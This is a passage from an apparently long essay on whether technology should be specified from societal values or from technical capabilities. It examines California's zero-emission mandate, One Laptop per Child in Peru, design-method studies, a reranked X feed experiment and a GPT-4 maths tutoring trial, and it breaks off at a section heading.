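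General Motors began leasing its electric car, the EV1, that same year, two years before the quota, which it no longer had to meet, would have taken effect. Honda followed in 1997 with what CARB (2026) describes as the first battery car from a major carmaker that didn't use lead-acid batteries. The mandate probably brought these cars out sooner, but neither company sold nearly as many as CARB had wanted.

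The rule gradually became more flexible. From 1998, carmakers could earn partial credit for extremely clean cars that still had an exhaust pipe, though CARB's fact sheet, *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), maintains that the goal "never changed". CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* reports that the board upheld the mandate at a later review despite worries about supply, demand and cost. Ten other states adopted it, according to Automotive Fleet, while the largest carmakers asked for more time to make batteries and fuel cells cheaper.

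In 2022 CARB adopted a second, much stricter mandate that would end sales of new conventional petrol cars by 2035. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022) blames the first mandate's failure on disinformation from fossil-fuel interests and on officials who gave in. Legal Planet blames technology that advanced more slowly than regulators had expected. Both explanations can be true, because carmakers can more easily persuade a regulator to back down when the batteries really are poor.

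The latest threat to the policy is political. California needs a waiver from the EPA to set its own car standards, and in June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress that cancelled the waiver for the 2035 rule. A year later, the administration reclassified four waivers that the EPA had already granted, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026). The EPA now called the waivers "rules", which Congress can cancel through a special procedure that doesn't apply to orders, as Mindock (2026) explains in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*. On 2 September 2026 a federal judge sided with California, but the injunction is temporary, as Beamer (2026) reports in *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*,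 so carmakers still can't be sure which standards they will have to meet.

Meanwhile, zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1 per cent of new car sales in California in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). The share was unusually high because buyers were hurrying to claim a federal tax credit that expired at the end of September. The state had passed the original target of 10 per cent around 2021, about 18 years late.

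It is hard to tell how much of this California's rule caused, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. The missing battery came largely from the portable electronics industry, where lithium-ion batteries were first sold. Subsidies and competition from new carmakers also helped. The rule contributed somewhat to that competition, because Tesla earned money by selling its surplus credits to companies that had too few.

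### A laptop for a hundred dollars

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child in January 2005. He wanted to give poor children the means to teach themselves and each other. In a lecture published by the Carnegie Council, he called it "an education project; not a laptop project". He had also decided that each child needed a laptop and that it should cost $100. When people told him this was impossible, he took it as a reason to try.

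Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma (2009), in *One laptop per child*, report that Negroponte expected to ship 100 to 150 million machines by the end of 2007. The world was then producing fewer than 50 million laptops a year. His engineers did build the XO, a low-power computer with a case sealed against dirt and a screen that children could read in bright sunlight.

One Laptop per Child missed its target price, however. In 2006 Negroponte expected the laptop to start at $130 to $140 and reach $100 by the end of 2008, according to BetaNews' *$100 Laptop Gets Price Increase* (2006). By September 2007 the price was $188 and $100 had become a long-term goal, according to RCPmag's *Famed '$100 Laptop' Now $188* (2007). Nigeria had promised to buy a million laptops but didn't, partly because of the price. Total sales were a small fraction of the forecast. Warschauer and Ames's *Can One Laptop per Child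 Save the World's Poor?* (2010) counts about 1.5 million laptops delivered or ordered by August 2010.

#### The trial in Peru

Peru bought more XO laptops than any other country. Officials chose at random which of several hundred poor rural primary schools would get them in 2009, which let researchers measure the laptops' effect.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) compared 318 of these schools after 15 months. The schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others 0.12. Children used computers much more, both at school and at home, but did no better in mathematics or language. An earlier version of the study, from 2012, had reported gains in general cognitive skills, such as completing patterns, but the final version calls that evidence inconclusive.

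Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore summarises a follow-up of 531 other schools from the same random assignment, with data up to 2019. Of these, 296 had joined the programme and 235 had not, according to a working paper by the same team, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024).

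| Outcome | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Second-grade test scores, 2009–2016 | No significant effect; a gain above 0.05 standard deviations is ruled out |
| Pupils who moved up a grade each year | 1 percentage point fewer |
| Finishing primary or secondary school, or enrolling at university | No significant effect |
| Skill in using the XO | Large gain, about 0.4 standard deviations |
| Skill in using the internet | No effect |
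| Cognitive skills | No significant effect overall |

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average pupil up about two places in a class of a hundred, so the laptops had at most a very small benefit for second-grade scores. Pupils also appear to have been slightly less likely to finish primary school on time, but the estimate is too uncertain to be sure of any harm.

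The comparison could hide part of a benefit, because schools outside the programme began to get XO laptops in 2011 and had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. But Cueto and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

#### Where the fault lay

The goal of educating poor children was sound, and missing the $100 price target does not explain the result in Peru. The government paid about $200 a laptop and still gave one to almost every pupil in the programme. A price of $100 would have put laptops in more schools, but there is no reason to think the pupils there would have learned more from them.

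The rollout was certainly poor. Negroponte thought that teachers were not "the major agents of change", and he opposed pilot projects and controlled trials. Warschauer and Ames quote him comparing the laptop to electricity, which nobody would insist on testing before giving it to people. They report that only 7 per cent of the Peruvian teachers in an early evaluation received any help using the laptops for teaching. In the follow-up study's survey of 140 schools, teachers in the programme were much more likely than other teachers to have had training, but their digital skills were no better, and they used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more.

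Pilot projects might also have revealed faults in the machine. Its thin keyboard wore out in normal use, and a third of the technical problems reported in Uruguay required replacing the keyboard.

Yet Uruguay's experience suggests that a better rollout wouldn't have been enough. Its government gave laptops to primary pupils across the country, connected nearly all of them to the internet at school and offered free repairs. *Laptops in the Long-Run* reports that a study of Uruguayan children who grew up with the programme found no effect on whether they enrolled in or finished secondary school, or went on to higher education. That study compared age groups instead of randomly chosen schools, so it is weaker evidence than the Peruvian trial. It also does not show whether the children learned more in class.

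The most serious mistake came earlier, when Negroponte's team moved from the goal to the device. In van de Poel's terms, the value was education, the requirement was one cheap laptop per child, and the norm connecting them was that children should be able to teach themselves. The team treated this norm as obvious. Cueto and colleagues report that technology has often improved learning in poor countries when pupils used it in a structured programme, such as guided lessons after school. A team that started from learning might have designed the lessons first and then chosen equipment to suit them.

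One Laptop per Child might have chosen something other than a computer. Warschauer and Ames cite an estimate that a laptop programme costs about $75 per pupil per year, when Rwanda was spending a total of $109 per pupil on primary education. In Kenya, treating children for intestinal worms cost 50 cents per pupil per year and raised school participation by 14 per cent. India's education ministry declined to join the project mainly because it had other uses for the money.

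One Laptop per Child was less of a value-first project than it seemed, because Negroponte and his colleague Seymour Papert had been giving computers to children in poor countries since 1982, starting with schools near Dakar. Their brief excluded teachers, textbooks and deworming tablets, much as the company's brief excluded every fall alarm that didn't use the company's camera chip.

The project did have one large effect that its founders hadn't planned. Kraemer and colleagues credit it with encouraging the computer industry to develop small, cheap laptops called netbooks, which sold 10 million units in 2008. Most buyers were city dwellers who could already afford a computer.

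### Comparing the cases

| | Clean Air Act, 1970 | California's mandate, 1990 | One Laptop per Child, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from existing technology | No production car could meet the limits | Electric cars existed, but with poor batteries | Laptops existed, but cost too much |
| Enforcement | Federal law | State regulation | None |
| Freedom to choose the means | Any technology | Any in theory, batteries in practice | One device |
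| Readiness to revise | Congress postponed all three limits and relaxed one | CARB reviewed the rule every two years and often relaxed it | The charity changed prices and order sizes but not its theory of learning |
| Result | New-car emissions per mile down by over 99%, at least half of it due to standards | 10% of sales about 18 years late; the mandate's share of the credit is unknown | No measurable gain in learning |

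Three cases can't show how often such targets succeed, especially when people remember them for their ambition. A list of famous cases leaves out the ordinary ones, as do the studies that trace innovations to their origins. *Radical Technology-Forcing* describes some of these ordinary cases. American companies met nearly all of the first round of certain pollution standards by fitting existing equipment to the end of the pipe, so those standards forced very little new technology. But Lee and colleagues cite further successes, including substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and better equipment for removing sulphur from power-station smoke.

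The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but they suggest that a target's distance from existing technology does not determine whether it brings a benefit. One Laptop per Child came within a factor of two of its target price, yet achieved the least. Distance seems to have affected delay more, since carmakers needed about a decade to clean up exhaust and about three decades to sell electric cars in large numbers.

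Congress limited tailpipe emissions in 1970 without naming a device, which probably helped because engineers could pursue whatever worked. But that freedom was useful only because the limit applied to something close to the harm. Negroponte's goal was a low-priced laptop, so inviting every company in the world to compete on price would still have produced only laptops, whether or not they improved education.

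The best evidence about enforcement comes from another rule for carmakers. In 1970 federal regulators ordered them to fit front seats with "passive" protection, which works even if the occupants do nothing, by July 1973. The regulators had airbags in mind, and the industry had introduced some by then. Yet Lee and colleagues report that the safety programme progressed unevenly and, in the view of experts, missed its goals. They cite Gerard and Lave's explanation that the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for a long delay. Carmakers therefore had more reason to invest in converters than in airbags, and ​more to gain from fighting the airbag rule.

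Even the EPA may not have convinced every carmaker that it would enforce the law. A passage reproduced in *Regulator credibility* reports that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in cleaner exhaust. It also cites *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), which suggests that Chrysler may not have done so because it didn't expect enforcement.

Lee and colleagues think this account gives too little weight to engineering. A carmaker that has introduced an airbag may not have solved the problems of producing it, which requires long cooperation with suppliers. If airbags were less ready than converters, credibility alone doesn't explain the difference in outcomes.

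Regulators find it hard to make a threat that companies believe while remaining willing to revise it. CARB could rewrite its own rule, and any carmaker that held back in the early 1990s expecting it to give way turned out to be right. But if the board had insisted on its quotas for 1998, it would have forced companies to build cars that few people wanted to buy. Congress handled the problem somewhat better. It postponed its deadlines by five or six years but kept two of the three limits unchanged, so companies that had invested in converters still needed them.

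## What do studies of design methods show?

Researchers who study design methods can come closer to a fair comparison of starting points than a historical case like the 1970 Clean Air Act allows, because they can give people a task and change how they begin it. Most have measured only the ideas people produce. Few have followed an idea into a working product, and fewer still have measured whether the product helped anyone. There is fairly good evidence that people who think about values come up with different ideas, but much less evidence that better products follow.

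### A teddy bear, a courier app and three ethical theories

The most detailed figures come from *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), a study in Vienna that compared two ways of planning a digital product. The 71 participants, all master's students, worked on a smart teddy bear, an app that organises bicycle couriers, or a telemedicine system that refers patients to specialists. After about six hours of lectures, they drew up a conventional product roadmap, a plan of features that takes account of technical trends, competitors and users' presumed needs.

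Several weeks later, after six more hours of teaching, they planned the same product again, this time working through the three ethical theories in the IEEE 7000 process: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.

The telemedicine students worked in teams, so the researchers compared 54 sets of answers. They counted an idea in the second task only if the same student or team hadn't already had it.

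| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 more |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 more |
| Kinds of value covered (technical, economic, social and so on) | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The design of the study probably inflates these large differences. Every student did the roadmap first, so by the second task they had known the product for weeks. Leaving out repeated ideas doesn't remove that advantage. The second task also consisted of three exercises, so its 17.8 value ideas average 5.9 per exercise, hardly more than the 5.4 from the single roadmap. Students who had drawn up three more roadmaps might have had plenty of new ideas too.

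Extra time probably doesn't explain all the new ideas. The utilitarian exercise came before the other two and produced 9.3 new value ideas by itself, although the students had already used up their most obvious ones. The kinds of ideas also changed. In the roadmaps, 62 per cent of the value ideas were technical, such as security and ease of use, compared with 5 per cent in the ethical task. The share that concerned individual people, such as their free time or their control over their own lives, rose from 19 to 51 per cent. More roadmaps would presumably have produced more features rather than the worry that a child who grows up with a digital companion may lack courage without it.

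The difference in harms, zero versus ten, is the easiest result to explain because the ethical task told students to list harms and the roadmap task didn't. Nobody planning a talking toy or an online doctor volunteered a danger, but the students could think of plenty when asked. Adding the question "What could go wrong?" to the roadmap might have closed much of the gap without any ethical theory.

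Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution because they didn't vary the order of the tasks. They also didn't rate how useful the ideas were, and they counted an idea as original if few other students had it. Spiekermann had developed the method they were testing, and the students later took an exam on it. The method also produced few ideas about the environment (about 1 per cent of the value ideas in the ethical task), even though the students had filled their products with AI features that use energy.

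Both tasks started from a product the researchers had chosen. A student who concluded that small children are better off with an ordinary bear was still supposed to improve the smart one. The study therefore supports the weak claim that values are a useful check on designs chosen for other reasons, but it didn't test value-first specification. The researchers also didn't follow any idea through to a finished product, so they couldn't learn whether a child, a courier or a patient would have been better off.

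### Needs and capabilities in intensive care

In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) concluded that designers who started from users' problems tended to propose AI systems that nobody could build. This seems to favour capability-first development.

The researchers collected 40 common AI features, from spam filters to automatic parking, and sorted what these features do into a list of eight capabilities, such as detecting, forecasting and generating. They then asked ten students to invent AI features for a ride-hailing service and a holiday rental service, using the list only for the second. The list gave the students a wider range of ideas but not better ones. Most of their proposals were hard or impossible to build and of doubtful value. For example, several students wanted to predict whether a customer would cancel, which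 is too uncertain to forecast well from past bookings.

After this failure, the researchers re-examined their 40 features and noticed that 25 were useful even with an accuracy below about 90 per cent. A watch that counts steps, for example, only has to be accurate enough to compare one day with another. The students, however, had mostly chosen difficult problems where AI would have to be nearly perfect.

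For their third experiment, the researchers worked with an intensive care team that had data from 39 units in 18 hospitals. The whole group had 22 members: ten healthcare professionals, six data scientists, and six designers and design researchers. They held two workshops, each with 15 to 17 people.

| | First workshop | Second workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Problems that clinicians remembered from their work | Examples of AI capabilities, none of them medical |
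| Question to clinicians | What causes you trouble, and how might AI help? | Where would this capability be useful to you? |
| Ease of building | Almost no ideas were easy to build | Some ideas were easy to build and valuable |
| Usefulness | About half seemed relevant and useful | Mostly medium to high |
| Typical idea | Work out the right sedation for a patient on a ventilator | Predict which medicines the ward will need tomorrow and order them early |

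The sedation system in the last row would have to be very accurate, because too little sedation leaves a patient in pain and too much can cause delirium and lasting psychological harm. A medicine missed by the ordering system is easier to correct, because a nurse can order it from the pharmacy, as nurses do now.

The evidence for this contrast is slight. Yildirim and colleagues plotted the ideas on a chart and described the pattern, but they didn't report how many ideas fell into each category. They compared only two workshops, and the group had already practised by the second. The researchers also changed two things at once, because in the second workshop they pushed back whenever someone proposed an idea that needed near-perfect accuracy. Doing so might have improved the first workshop too. The people who ran the workshops also contributed ideas and helped to judge them. "Easy to build"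 was an estimate, and nobody built anything to check it.

More fundamentally, the result doesn't count against value-first specification because everyone in the first workshop had to answer a clinical problem with AI. Yildirim and colleagues say that users' needs often point to problems where AI won't help, and they compare their own efforts to fixing screws with a hammer. A hospital that had started from patients' welfare, without committing to AI, could have used that information and, for example, hired another nurse. Their finding resembles Norman's view that research into users' needs doesn't lead to breakthroughs, but it applies only to teams that have already chosen the technology.

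AI models can do far more now than in 2023, which changes part of the result. The second most common theme in the first workshop was automated documentation, such as writing up notes from clinicians' conversations. General-purpose models can now draft such notes. The clinicians asked for this useful feature shortly before it became easy to provide, and a team that kept strictly to the list of common features might have skipped it. The researchers called the list "version 1.0" and expected it to grow with generative AI, so teams using such a list need to keep it up to date.

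Other obstacles depend less on the model's capability. A system can't learn the right dose of sedation if the necessary records don't exist, and a wrong dose is just as harmful when it comes from a better model. The advice to ask early how accurate a system must be, and what happens when it is wrong, will therefore probably stay useful longer than any list of capabilities. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, a 2024 follow-up, continued the search for feasible and clinically relevant uses of AI in intensive care.

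### How practitioners choose and develop ideas

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied whether professionals would consider ethics alongside cost and technical risk when narrowing down a list of ideas. They recruited 15 people who worked on AI products and divided them into four teams, each acting as the staff of a fictional education company. Everyone rated six AI concepts on 15 questions, such as how much users would gain, whether the data were good enough and who might suffer harm. Each team then placed the concepts on a chart of risk against benefit.

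All four teams rejected a system that grades teachers and one that watches pupils' faces for signs of cheating, judging both to be risky and of little benefit. They mostly favoured a career adviser and a programming tutor. They decided that the grading system's danger to teachers outweighed its benefit to the school administrators who would use it, even though teachers would neither use nor buy it.

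This agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers based their risky concepts on sources such as a database of AI incidents, so the teams had to recognise kinds of system that had already caused trouble. The rating sheet also included direct questions about harm, as did Bednar and Spiekermann's ethical task. Because the company was fictional, nobody lost a contract by rejecting a concept. Jung and colleagues had no comparison teams working without the rating sheet, so they can't tell how much it improved the choice.

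The discussions showed more than the ratings. Teams quickly agreed about risks but argued at length about benefits, often asking who would receive them. Automatic essay marking, for instance, would help teachers, but schools would pay for it. Participants also kept trying to rescue weak concepts. Like the company with the camera chip, they nearly always kept the technology and changed the customer or the purpose. One participant wanted to turn the essay marker into a tool for exam practice.

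Most of the 15 said that in their real jobs they had no say in which new products to make. The few who had a say reported that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky projects that followed market trends. If this is common, a better method for designers will have little effect, because they join the project after somebody else has chosen it.

Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, came closer to testing design that starts from values. They asked 18 designers to choose one value from a list of ten, then spend 20 minutes inventing an AI tool for designers based on it, with help from a chatbot or image generator. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their value into anything concrete. One designer wanted to support creativity but couldn't say what that meant for an interface.

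Efficiency was the most popular choice, and the researchers suspect that the designers' everyday tools had made it seem natural. Thirteen designers accepted early suggestions from the AI partly because they sounded technically expert and appeared to fit the value. Some of the resulting designs didn't serve the value at all. A design for "autonomy" checked designers' work against company standards but gave them no visible way to overrule it. A design for "sustainability" would probably have needed constant data collection and retraining, and the sketch didn't account for the energy this would use.

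The designers were better at noticing that a suggestion was wrong than at describing what would be right. One felt that the AI gave users the appearance of choice without real control, but couldn't explain exactly why. This fits the Vienna result, where students who had to look for harms found ten each. It also suggests that designers could start by asking what would violate a value before asking what would fulfil it.

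The study had no comparison group and gave designers only 20 minutes. They worked alone with a single value and interviewed no one the tool would affect, so, as Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stress, it wasn't a trial of value sensitive design. It is better evidence of what happens when designers go straight from a value to a sketch, skipping the norms in the middle of van de Poel's hierarchy. They can then easily label a sketch "autonomy" even if the product would reduce it.

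### From ideas to products

None of these studies of ideas ended with a working product, and reviews of value sensitive design suggest that this is a wider problem. Bednar and Spiekermann cite a 2021 review by Winkler and Spiekermann in which more than half of the projects included an analysis of harms and benefits, which belongs to the early stages. Gerdes and Frandsen subtitled their 2023 review of almost three decades of the method "What happened to the technical investigations?" Cociancig and Heuer likewise found that AI projects hardly ever reported a second round of work.

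A team that never builds and tests its design can't find out whether its specifications are sound or whether the design serves the value. The browser cookie researchers, for example, added "minimal distraction" to their criteria only after testing their redesign with users.

Evidence also comes from people who have seen products fail. Yildirim et al. and Jung et al. both repeat an estimate that about 85 per cent of AI projects fail, though "failure" can mean anything from a model that doesn't work to a product that loses money. In 2024 the American research institute RAND published interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The interviewees described leaders who misunderstood the problem or explained it badly, and teams that cared more about using the latest technology than about solving a problem for users, which supports starting from a purpose.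 They also described organisations that lacked the necessary data or infrastructure, or gave AI a problem that was too hard for it. Those failures support finding out early what is feasible.

These interviews fit the moderate claim that values set the goal and feasibility shapes the means. But engineers may be quicker to blame their managers than themselves, and the interviews cover only failures, just as Norman's list covers only successful inventions. Successful projects may also have had confused leaders and poor data, so researchers would have to compare failed and successful projects to learn which causes matter.

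To test value-first specification directly, researchers could give 40 engineering teams the same budget and randomly assign half of them to the town council's brief and half to the company's. They would then install what the teams built and count how many residents got help within an hour of a fall. None of the studies of ideas comes close to this. Such a trial would be expensive, and the company could object that the count favours the council because it measures the council's goal. Until somebody runs one, the claim that starting from values produces better products rests mainly on argument and individual cases.

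### A social media feed with a different objective

One line of research starts with a societal value and measures an effect on people. Social media companies rank posts with algorithms designed to maximize an objective, which usually depends on engagement. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) set out to derive the objective from a societal value instead.

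They started from research in political science, where scholars had already broken down "anti-democratic attitudes" into eight parts that they could measure in surveys. These include support for political violence, distrust of other people and opposition to working with the other party. The researchers turned the survey measures into instructions for human raters, then into instructions for a large language model that scores each post. In van de Poel's terms, the derivation looks roughly like this:

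| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | A healthy democracy |
| Norm | A feed should not spread attitudes that destroy good faith between political opponents |
| Measure | Eight attitudes from political science |
| Requirement, in the later field experiment | Move down every political post that expresses at least four of the eight |

Jia and colleagues tested the idea before automating it, by rating a set of political posts by hand and showing them in different arrangements to 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. People whose feed put the worst posts lower down felt 0.25 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than people whose feed was ranked by engagement. If hostility follows a bell curve, the average person in the first group was less hostile than about 60 per cent of the second. Replacing the worst posts had a slightly smaller effect, 0.20 standard deviations.

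The researchers then had the language model GPT-4 score the posts. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A new experiment with 558 people again found a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations. But participants in these experiments read posts that the researchers had selected, which is very different from opening one's own feed.

#### The field experiment on X

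*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, applied the method to people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and reordered it within about three seconds. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own randomly chosen control group, whose feed stayed the same. The study ran in the summer of 2024, during an American election campaign, and 1,256 people finished it.

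| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, while using the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
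| Sadness, while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. Two degrees on a scale of 100 is a small change in one person's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the long decline in how warmly Americans feel about the other party. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny or twice as large as estimated. The finding is more credible because two separate experiments moved people's feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and because the effect was similar for both parties. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

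The results are good evidence that a feed's objective affects how people feel about their political opponents, at least for a week. They don't show how long the effect lasts, and the differences in anger and sadness were gone in the survey taken afterwards. The participants came from online survey panels, used X in a browser on a computer and had at least some politics in their feeds, so they may differ from people who mostly scroll on a phone. Warmth towards the other party is also only a proxy for a healthy democracy, because someone can feel warmer and still support a candidate who ignores election results.

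The requirement could disadvantage people outside the experiment. Jia and colleagues found that readers didn't regard the reranked feeds as a threat to free speech, but didn't ask the indirect stakeholders whose posts had moved down. Some of these people may have posted harsh but accurate complaints about a politician, which a language model could misclassify as mere hostility.

Earlier researchers had tried to reduce polarisation by changing things that were easier to control. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, they changed how much people saw from like-minded sources, or showed posts in chronological order, and found no evidence of an effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too diffuse, whereas theirs acts directly on the harmful content. This comparison is the best support in these studies for deriving a requirement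 from the value itself, but it isn't controlled, because the experiments differed in platform, year and length.

Even here, the design didn't start from values alone. The researchers took the social media feed as given, and a person who began with "a healthy democracy" might have chosen to build something quite different. They also relied on large language models, which other people had developed for other reasons, and which first made it practical to score every post in seconds by what it expresses. And political scientists had already done the slow work of defining the eight attitudes to measure. A designer who starts from dignity or a sense of community would have to do much of that work first.

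A company might also hesitate to adopt the new objective. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared, and they expect any effect to be small. But the group with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. This difference could easily be chance, but if it were real, a business that sells advertising would notice a fall of about a sixth. The company could learn more by running a longer trial on millions of accounts, whereas outside researchers can rerank the feed only for people who agree to install an extension.

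## How does beginning with values change the way a technology is evaluated?

When researchers re-ranked people's feeds on X, they judged the result by how warmly readers felt towards the other party, not by how accurately a language model had scored the posts. This is outcome evaluation, which means judging a technology by what changes for the people it affects. The idea was already present in AI by 2019, when *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (Luccioni and Bengio, 2019) reported an IEEE initiative's proposal that developers make greater human wellbeing a primary criterion of success, instead of isolated measures such as accuracy.

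Anyone who starts from societal values has to change what they measure, what they compare it with, who sets the pass mark, how long they monitor a technology, and what they do when it fails.

### Testing a fall alarm

Suppose two companies offer the town council wrist alarms. In the laboratory, alarm A detects 95 per cent of falls and alarm B 85 per cent, so an engineer comparing only detection rates would choose A. The council tries each alarm with 1,000 residents for a year, and over the same year follows 1,000 residents who get handrails and 1,000 who get nothing new. The results below are invented.

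| Option | Falls detected in the laboratory | Falls in the year | Falls followed by help within an hour | Falls followed by a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Alarm A | 95% | 300 | 160 | 140 |
| Alarm B | 85% | 300 | 195 | 105 |
| Handrails | – | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The council measures what happens to residents, and alarm B does better on that measure. Its sensor is worse, but the alarm is waterproof, so people keep it on in the bath.

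The evaluation also depends on what each technology is compared with. Residents with alarm B got prompt help after 195 falls, but they would have got it after about 90 of those anyway because a visitor or a spouse was there, so the alarm's benefit is prompt help after the other 105 or so. The council also has to compare the alarms with other uses of the money. Handrails prevented 100 falls and left no more people waiting for hours than alarm A did. Yet they achieve nothing by the goal in the council's brief, because only 30 per cent of falls in homes with handrails led to prompt help, the same share as in homes with nothing new. The council can see the benefit of handrails only because it included them in the comparison even though its brief had excluded them.

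If a company chooses the pass mark after seeing its own results, almost any product can pass. The council should therefore ask residents what they would consider good enough and set the mark before the trial. If the council required help to arrive within an hour after at least 60 per cent of falls, alarm B would pass with 65 per cent and alarm A would fail with 53.

Somebody who doesn't profit from selling a product should check whether it meets its standard, though somebody still has to choose the right standard. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for outside assessors, modelled on business accounting. The assessors interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and judge both how an organisation built the system and its outcomes. The researchers tried the procedure on a company's document-tagging tool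 and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. But assessors judge outcomes from evidence such as data, models and experimental results, so they might complete the procedure without finding out whether more people got a home.

A year is a reasonable length for the trial because neighbours who answer every alarm in the first month may stop after repeated false alarms. Some effects take longer to appear. Researchers needed years of school records to find out how little Peru's laptops had done for learning.

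Finally, the council has to decide whether a failure lies in the alarm or in its specification. If alarm A misses falls that its specification requires it to detect, its engineers have to improve the alarm. If it meets every requirement and residents still lie on the floor for hours, the specification is wrong, and the council should revise it or withdraw the alarm. A capability-first company could instead keep the alarm and look for different customers.

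### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

A school trial in Turkey shows how much the evaluation of a technology can depend on what is measured. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. The trial used GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), describes the trial.

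*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had their textbooks and notes, and others also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor that used the same model with different instructions. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was supposed to give hints without giving away the answer.

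| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score (out of 100) | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam score (out of 100) | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Students' own impression, compared with the textbook group | – | No worse in the exam, and no less learned | Better in the exam |

Practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the plain chatbot and by 127 per cent with the tutor. Exam scores fell by 17 per cent with the plain chatbot and hardly changed with the tutor. The exam result for the plain chatbot is fairly uncertain, since the standard error implies a loss of between about 1 and 10 points. The tutor's exam result is consistent with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

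A company that measured practice scores would count both the tutor and the plain chatbot as successes. If it asked students, they would tell it, wrongly, that the tutor had improved their exam results and that the plain chatbot had done no harm. A school that measured exam scores would reject the plain chatbot. It would also have little reason to buy the tutor, because students learned about as much from a textbook, which needs no laptops and no extra work from teachers. The researchers rightly emphasise that the tutor largely avoided the chatbot's harm, but that is a lower standard than beating the best alternative.

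Whether the exam is the right measure depends on which value evaluators start from, so they have to settle that before they can say whether the chatbot worked. An accounting firm whose staff will always have AI might reasonably care most about what they can do with it. A school usually wants students to be able to solve problems themselves, partly so that they can notice when an AI is wrong.

A value-first evaluator would also want to know what students remembered at the end of the year. The trial doesn't show this because students took each exam in the same session as the practice.

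#### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-4 answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Even so, a better model might not have prevented the harm.

Bastani and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing problems on which the chatbot was more and less reliable. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores considerably but had little clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students learned less mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions instead of working them out. If so, a chatbot that never makes mistakes could raise practice scores further but leave students just as unprepared for the exam, or more so, since they would have less reason to think for themselves.

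Later evidence is thinner but points the same way. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that combined many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. Neither model is recent, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as further evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. Repeating the Turkish trial with a current model would be more informative than either study.

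### A medical trial with the same lesson

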